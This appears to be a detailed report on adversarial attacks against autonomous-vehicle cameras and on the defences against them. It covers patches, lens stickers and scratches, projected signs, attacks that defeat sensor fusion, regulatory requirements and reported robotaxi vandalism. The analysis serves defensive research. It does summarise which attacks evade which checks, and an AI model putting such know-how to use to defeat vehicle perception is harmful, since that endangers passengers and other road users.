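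$$k=p+b-1$$

bands. In the worst case, the patch moves all $k$ votes from the correct label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2k$. The correct label is therefore certain to win if its original lead is more than $2k$.

The table applies this to an image 224 columns wide, with bands of 4 columns and 224 votes. The first two rows use the figure from the JackZebra simulation, where the back of a car filled about 5% of the image's width at 12 metres.

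| Attack | Columns affected | Votes it can change | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch across the back of a car, 12 m ahead | 11 | 14 | More than 28 |
| The same patch, 3 m ahead | 45 | 48 | More than 96 |
| Lens sticker with dots across the whole frame | Up to 224 | 224 | More than 448, which is impossible |

The proof assumes that the attacker controls one bounded region of the image, so it fails for the sticker. EvilEye's display also spreads dots over the frame, and electromagnetic interference can put strips across the image at many heights. A single horizontal laser stripe would also touch every vertical band, though a version of the defence with horizontal bands could contain it.

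Even an attack on a single sign can violate the assumption that only part of the image is corrupted. A sign classifier usually receives a picture cropped to the sign, so a poster, a projected pattern or GhostStripe's coloured stripes can cover its entire input.

Each band shows less than 2% of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images and often fails to reach the lead the proof requires. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the answer is correct and the proof holds. The proof doesn't help against a plain picture of a pedestrian, because the classifier correctly identifies what the picture shows.

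### Checking how an object moves

A real object's position and size change smoothly, in ways that depend on what it is, so software can compare a tracked object's motion with what is normal for its class. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe camera defences that check for implausible changes over time or for objects that don't fit the scene. They conclude that such checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare.

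A motion check could catch the attack in the tracker-hijacking example, which moved the box of a car 120 pixels wide by 36 pixels in one frame. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, that is 0.54 metres in a thirtieth of a second, or 16 metres per second sideways, which is impossible for a car in its lane. But ordinary detections also jump around, and an error of 6 pixels would look like a sideways speed of 2.7 metres per second, so the check's speed limit has to allow for some implausible motion.

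An attacker could stay below the limit by spreading the shift over six frames, but would then have to control the box for longer. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an attack on motion prediction in which keeping up the error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

A car can also use motion to estimate the real size of a stationary sign. The sign's height in the image, $h$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so $1/h$ falls steadily as the car approaches at a constant speed $v$. If it falls at a rate $r$ per second and the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, the real height is

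$$H=\frac{v}{f\,r}$$

If a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the car approaches a sign at 10 metres per second, a sign whose image grows from 25 to 38 pixels high in one second must be about 0.73 metres high. This is close to the 0.76 metres of a real stop sign. A sign shown on a small screen would give a much lower figure, but a life-size poster would pass this size check.

The calculation needs time. A tenth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device, but the sign in this example would grow by less than one pixel in that time. Motion checks also can't detect the error when the classifier misreads a real sign throughout the approach, because the sign moves as expected.

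### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a share $a$ of signs are fake, and the check catches a share $d$ of the fakes but rejects a share $e$ of the real signs, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{a\,d}{a\,d+(1-a)\,e}$$

GhostBusters, the false-sign detector, caught 99.4% of false signs in its test and raised no false alarms, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 1,700 real signs. At that rate, a car passing 100 signs per trip would reject a real sign about once every 17 trips, and if one sign in a million were false, only about one alarm in 600 would be for a false sign.

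Ignoring a real stop sign can be worse than obeying a false one, so when a sign triggers an alarm, the car should probably look for other evidence before ignoring it.

### Maps and other cameras

A map that includes traffic signs can reveal both hidden and false ones. If an attacker hides a stop sign, the car can still stop because the map shows one there. The map is less useful around roadworks, where a sign missing from the map may be new and real. A car might be programmed to stop when either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign. This protects it well against hidden signs, but a false stop sign can still make it stop.

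Kühr and colleagues note that combining camera images with map data is an established technique. They also suggest digital signalling units, though researchers have hardly studied their security benefits. An attacker might forge digital messages too, so the messages would need their own protection.

A second camera helps most when the attacker has tampered with only one lens. If two cameras cover the same area, a sticker or scratch on one lens will make their images differ. But an altered sign looks the same to both, apart from the viewing angle.

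*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) tested a side camera as a defence against altered stop signs in the CARLA simulator. A car travelling at 85 km/h normally stopped about 4 metres before the sign, but 10 metres past it when the sign was altered. When the side camera triggered full braking, the car stopped 3 metres before the sign. A second defence, which used the car's speed and distance to the sign to calculate how hard to brake, stopped the car 7 metres before the sign.

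Adjusting the brakes compensates for late detection but does not help if the camera never detects the sign. The side camera worked here because it detected the altered sign early enough, but it may not do so if the pattern is optimised for both viewing angles. Romano Martinez and colleagues drew their patterns in an image editor, based on published attacks, and did not optimise them against either defence.

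They also tested the two defences together at five sign positions and report that the car reliably stopped. In one case, however, the car began braking 25.6 metres from the altered sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. Braking steadily from 85 km/h over that time would cover about 30 metres, so the car may have passed the sign before stopping.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so they can reveal an object that exists only in the camera image. They can also reveal a wrong distance. If a camera estimates a distance $z_c$ with a typical error $\sigma_c$, and a lidar measures $z_l$ with a typical error $\sigma_l$, a simple check raises an alarm when

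$$|z_c-z_l|>3\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

In the strongest outdoor test of SLASH, scratches made a vehicle 20 metres away appear 6 metres farther away than it was. With a lidar error of 0.1 metres and a camera error of 1.5 metres, the limit would be 4.5 metres, so the check would catch the attack. If the camera's normal error were 3 metres, the limit would be 9 metres and the check would miss the attack.

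Even with no attack, normally distributed errors exceed this limit in 0.27% of comparisons. At 30 comparisons per second, they would cause a false alarm about every 12 seconds if the errors were independent. Waiting for several disagreements in a row would prevent most of these alarms but delay the response.

Sensor fusion combines measurements from different sensors into a single estimate, usually giving more weight to the sensor expected to be more accurate. This makes an attack on one sensor harder, but the result depends on which sensor is given the most weight, as the *ControlLoc* tests on Apollo showed. Fusion is also little help with road signs and traffic lights, which only the camera can read.

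Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation under sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 may therefore overstate the danger to cars with several kinds of sensor.

### Attacks that get past sensor fusion

An attacker can try to deceive a camera and a lidar with one object, because an object's shape determines both how it looks to the camera and where it reflects the lidar's laser pulses. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack by Cao's team in which a specially designed object disturbs both sensors, so that the vehicle fails to detect the object. Comparing the sensors would not reveal this attack, because both would wrongly indicate a clear road.

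Another attack in the survey, by Hallyburton's team, manipulates only the lidar. It places false measurements where they will dominate the combined result, so the undisturbed camera cannot correct the error. Sensors that share a source of information are also not fully independent checks on each other. A third attack, for example, sends false satellite-positioning signals, which can also distort the lidar data in vehicles that use their position to correct lidar measurements for their own movement.

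Attacking several sensors at once is harder because the attacker has to make the errors agree in place and time. However, a simple attack of this kind may need no optimisation. A life-size picture of a car on a solid board presents the camera with an image of a car and the lidar with a surface at the same distance. A lidar with high enough resolution could still detect that the surface is flat.

### Defences tested against an attacker who knows them

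A defence may stop existing attacks but fail against a new one designed to get around it. The table compares how researchers tested several defences.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certified patch defence | Any pattern within one region of the stated size | Proof that the answer cannot change, if the lead is large enough |
| GhostBusters | White-box attacks on its networks | More accurate than any of its four networks alone |
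| Retraining a depth model on scratched images | New scratches designed against the retrained model | Almost as much error as before at night |
| Retraining sign classifiers against projected patterns | Patterns not optimised against the retrained models | Attack success of 0.06% and 20% at 120 lux |
| Adjusted braking and side camera | Patterns modelled on published attacks | Car stopped before the sign in the main simulation |
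| Soiling detection | None | 94.0% of pixels correct |

The type of test matters when comparing the two retraining results, because only the scratch researchers redesigned their attack to defeat the retrained model. The attacks and models also differed, so the scratch result doesn't prove that retraining against projected patterns would fail too.

### What regulations and standards require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity requirements for approving new types of vehicle in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each vehicle type, add proportionate protections and test them before approval. They must also be able to detect attacks, keep data for investigating them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of the protections.

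The regulation's list of threats includes interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which seems to cover lasers, sound and electromagnetic signals aimed at a camera. Another entry covers compromised parts, which could include a lens altered in the supply chain. It is less clear whether the regulation covers altered road signs, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a poster on a sign doesn't touch any of these components. However, manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. The main requirements set no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

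The current text of UN R155 took effect on 10 January 2025. An earlier amendment, in force since January 2024, improved the examples of spoofing threats, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In May 2026, a UN working group was discussing separate approval for components and how far the regulation should apply to them, which could affect camera suppliers. The regulation has applied to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the security company VicOne.

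Manufacturers often use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these requirements. Under this standard, they identify possible attacks, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide how to treat the risk. Kühr and colleagues used the standard to classify the risk of attacks on the camera pipeline.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as low sun shining into a camera. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A manufacturer could therefore assess a faded stop sign under ISO 21448 and a poster designed to look like a faded stop sign under ISO/SAE 21434, even though the camera would record nearly the same image.

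## How the attacks compare with adversarial patches

Most physical attacks on vision systems change something in the scene, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*. The best known of these is the adversarial patch. The table compares printed patches with the other attacks on vehicle cameras. The last column gives the test that came closest to a real vehicle on a real road.

| Attack | Where the change sits | Vehicles affected | Access needed | Can it change? | Effect of light | Visibility | Most realistic test |
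|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Sign, road or another vehicle | All that pass and use a vulnerable model | The sign, road or other vehicle | No | Needs enough light for the camera to record it | In plain view, sometimes disguised as wear | Production cars |
| Plain picture of a sign or person | Screen, poster or projection | All that pass while it is showing | A screen, or somewhere to project | Yes, unless printed | Daylight washes out projections | Can appear for under a second | Production cars that braked by themselves |
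| Patch on a screen | Usually another vehicle | Those near the screen | A vehicle to carry the screen | Yes | Often weaker in strong sun | Can be hidden in an advertisement | Monitor on a real car, filmed from a moving car |
| Patches on a lead vehicle (JackZebra) | Screen ahead of the victim | The one behind | A position directly ahead | Yes | Heavy rain and low sun caused failures in simulation | In the passengers' view | Model cars indoors |
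| Translucent sticker | Lens | One | The lens, once | No | Little tested in direct sun | Visible on inspection | Plain film on a Tesla; optimised stickers on a webcam and a phone |
| Small display (EvilEye) | In front of the lens | One | The camera, to attach a device | Yes | Needs a grey filter in direct sun | Device visible on inspection | Hobby camera and miniature signs |
| Scratch (SLASH) | Lens or its cover | One | The lens, once | No, but it needs a trigger | Needs headlights or a strong reflection | Looks like wear | Camera on a tripod, with a car driving towards it |
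| Added lens (LensAttack) | In front of the lens | One | The camera, to attach the lens | No | Little, in principle | Visible on inspection | Camera on the roof of a car |
| Flickering lamp (GhostStripe) | Light on a sign | The one whose camera timing it matches | A place near the sign; one version also needs the camera's wiring | Yes | Weaker in bright light, perhaps also in the dark | Sign looks normally lit | Driving camera on a slow-moving car |
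| Electromagnetic interference | Data leaving the sensor | One | A place close to the camera | Yes | None, in principle | Small device | Real interference with photographs; simulated in driving scenes |
| Patch triggered by sound or a laser | Scene and sensor | The one that receives the trigger | Somewhere for the patch, and a trigger within range | Can be switched on and off | Laser untested in full sun | Patch in plain view, but inactive | Moving test vehicle |

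Only scene-side attacks have made a production car steer, brake or accelerate. The closest a camera-side attack has come is making a Tesla display a red traffic light as green. The difference may be partly because researchers can drive any car past a sticker or billboard, while an optimised lens attack has to suit the optics of one particular camera.

### A screen can carry a patch

A displayed attack can also be a patch attack, because "displayed" describes how the attacker shows the image and "patch" describes how the attacker designed it.

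| | Plain image | Image optimised against a model |
|---|---|---|
| Printed | Road sign added to a poster; tape on a speed-limit sign | Stickers on a stop sign; patch that looks like a dirty road |
| Displayed or projected | Projected pedestrian; stop sign on a billboard | Screens that hide a car, hijack a tracker or steer the car behind |

An attacker can use a plain image without access to the model, but needs the model or a close substitute to optimise one. Wang and colleagues retested printed patches on commercial cars and found that they rarely transferred.

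The choice between print and display mainly affects timing, concealment and how well the attack works in different lighting. It is less clear which is more effective. Ma and colleagues had almost the same success with a print as with a monitor. Chahe and colleagues found the screen much better, but their comparison may have been unfair to the print.

Han and colleagues sort attacks by whether they alter an object or the sensor, and by whether they can change during use. They also ask whether an attack can generate a pattern for the current situation. JackZebra and EvilEye can change during use, but in practice they only switch between patterns the attacker prepared in advance.

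Optimised lens stickers don't fit the grid above. Their blots can cover much of the image and move with the camera, so the stickers are closer to a universal perturbation than to a patch.

### Two seconds on the road

An illustrative calculation shows how differently a patch and a lens sticker appear to the camera. Suppose a camera has a focal length $f$ of 1,000 pixels, and the car approaches a stop sign at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The sign is 0.76 metres wide and stands 3 metres to the right of the camera's path. At a distance $Z$, its width $w$ and its position $x$ to the right of the image centre are

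$$w=\frac{0.76\,f}{Z}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x=\frac{3\,f}{Z}$$

The table compares the sign, a patch a quarter as wide as the sign, and a blot caused by a sticker on the lens. The blot covers the part of the image from 100 to 200 pixels right of centre.

| Distance to the sign | Width of the sign | Width of the patch | Sign's position right of centre | Is the sign's centre behind the blot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
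| 40 m | 19 pixels | 5 pixels | 75 pixels | No |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 6 pixels | 100 pixels | At the edge |
| 20 m | 38 pixels | 10 pixels | 150 pixels | Yes |
| 15 m | 51 pixels | 13 pixels | 200 pixels | At the edge |
| 12 m | 63 pixels | 16 pixels | 250 pixels | No |

The car covers the 28 metres from the first row to the last in 1.9 seconds. At 30 frames per second, the camera records 56 frames in that time. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 metres to stop. A patch therefore has about 1.6 seconds to hide the sign, and in the first of those frames the patch is only a few pixels wide.

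An adversarial patch stays on the sign throughout the approach, but its size in the image more than triples. The blot from a lens sticker keeps its size and stays in the same part of every frame, so it covers the sign for only one second. This may be one reason why the published lens stickers have several blots. A streak from a scratch avoids this problem when it follows the target vehicle's own lights.

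An attack's goal determines how much of the car's approach it must work for. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate the *continuity* of an error as low if it lasts for one frame, medium if it affects several frames unreliably, and high if it occurs reliably in every frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't score above medium. They say that hiding an object or making a car misread a sign requires high continuity. Hijacking a tracker requires only medium continuity, but the attacker has to place the false box precisely. They rate creating a false object as requiring only low continuity, which seems too lenient because typical trackers require several consecutive detections.

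Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that continuous errors are hard to produce with fixed patches. A lens sticker is present in every frame but doesn't necessarily cause an error in each one. The optimised sticker that Zolfi and colleagues tested hid fewer than half of the stop signs, so it would not earn a high rating either.

### Many vehicles briefly, or one persistently

A patch on a road sign can affect every passing vehicle, but each for only a couple of seconds, whereas a change to the lens can affect one vehicle until someone notices or repairs it.

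Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass the patched sign each day, and the patch can fool the model in one of every 100. At 1.9 seconds each, those 100 vehicles have the sign in view for a combined total of about three minutes. A single car with a sticker that hides stop signs would have about the same total exposure by itself if it passed 100 stop signs a day.

A patch would therefore be more useful to an attacker who wants to cause a crash and doesn't care whose. It could be especially effective against a robotaxi fleet in which every car has the same camera and software, whereas lens tampering would have to be repeated on each car. Lens tampering is better suited to targeting a particular person because, as Han and colleagues note, an attacker who alters objects has to know the victim's route in advance and change each object separately.

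The attacks also leave evidence in different places. A patch on a sign stays in public view but leaves no physical trace on the cars that pass it. A sticker or scratch on the camera stays with the car through washing and servicing, and an investigator could find it after a crash. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* concludes that defending against such attacks means inspecting the camera's optics, while defending against a patch means looking for suspicious objects in the scene.

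The same paper compares types of attack by whether the change is on the camera, works without further action by the attacker, needs no trigger, and persists. Only scratches have all four properties. But an attacker who has scratched a lens can't choose when the attack takes effect, while one using a laser can.

### Distance errors in metres

Success rates from these studies are hard to compare, but errors in distance estimates are at least measured in the same unit. The SLASH paper collects the following errors from physical experiments.

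| Attack | What the attacker changes | Error in estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-Jack | Objects arranged in the scene | 10.1 m |
| 3D²Fool | Camouflage texture on the target vehicle | 10.4 m |
| LensAttack | Extra lens in front of the camera | 2.7 m |
| SLASH, by day | Scratch on the lens cover | 4.7 m |
| SLASH, at night | Scratch on the lens cover | 7.0 m |

The researchers call this an order-of-magnitude comparison. The attacks alter different things, and the experiments used different equipment, models and ways of combining the measurements. The figures show that the attacks fall in the same general range, but they can't be used to rank them.

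The distance to the target alone could account for much of the spread in errors. If an attack makes a model overestimate every distance by 25%, the error is 2.5 metres for a vehicle 10 metres away and 10 metres for one 40 metres away. The same attack could appear near the bottom or the top of the table, depending on how far away the researchers parked the target.

A single figure can also represent a wide range of results. LensAttack's concave lenses, for example, shifted the estimates much more on a phone than on a car-mounted camera. For SLASH, the 4.7 metres in the table is probably some kind of average, since the largest daytime shift was about 6 metres.

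In the SLASH tests with an approaching vehicle, the depth model md4all placed the vehicle too far away by day and too close at night. The two SLASH figures may therefore reflect opposite dangers, delayed braking by day and needless braking at night.

Neither scene-side attack in the table is a simple printed patch on a vehicle. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* elsewhere cites such a patch from Cheng's team, which caused average distance errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video. That is within the range of the scratch results, so there is little basis for saying whether a patch or a scratch causes larger errors.

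### What people have done to robotaxis

Outside research, people have interfered with self-driving cars in much simpler ways. In February 2024, someone in San Francisco reportedly blocked the sensors of a Waymo robotaxi with two passengers inside. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 853*, Waymo's support staff advised the passengers to stay in the car, and the person left after a few minutes. The entry relies on one local news report and lacks details about which sensors the person blocked and how.

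People can stop a robotaxi without blocking a sensor. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how an activist group in San Francisco disabled dozens of driverless cars in 2023 by putting a cone on the bonnet. The operators, Waymo and Cruise, did not explain why this worked. Cuthbertson writes in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. If so, the trick resembles showing the camera an image of a false object, except that it uses a real cone to make the car respond to roadworks that do not exist.

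A person standing close to the car can have the same effect. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes how a man trapped three passengers for six minutes while he punched the windows. The car drove off once he moved far enough away.

Other reported cases are ordinary vandalism:

- Groups of people defaced three Waymo cars in one evening, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024).
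- Los Angeles police arrested a man after a video showed him pulling pieces off a Waymo's roof-mounted lidar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026).
- Police in Denver suspect one man of about 30 egg attacks on Waymo cars, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

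None of these three reports mentions a deliberate attempt to cover a camera, although paint or egg could easily cover one. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) cites vandalism of Waymo cars as a reason to study blocked lenses. It represents paint, stickers and mud with simple shapes, including scattered spots, squares and horizontal bands. In a test on 500 pairs of clean and obstructed images, the detector YOLOv8l found only 58.8% of objects in the obstructed ones.

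That is a large loss for an attack that requires no model or optimisation, although the attacker has little control over which objects disappear.

Choudhry and Das also tried to repair the images. Copying the hidden area from a matching clean picture restored the detection rate to 96.7%, but using a picture that didn't match left it at 58.6%, no better than without repair. A moving car would rarely have an exact match. When the program chose a repair method for each type of obstruction and used the result without checking it, the average rate per image fell to 30.4%. A quality check prevented this drop, but it relied on the clean version of the image, which a car with a covered lens would not have.

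None of the incident reports describes an optimised patch, a specially designed lens sticker or a scratch made to mislead a model. That absence is weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks, because a misread sign may go unreported and a scratch looks like wear. But anyone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone, so they have little reason to optimise a pattern.
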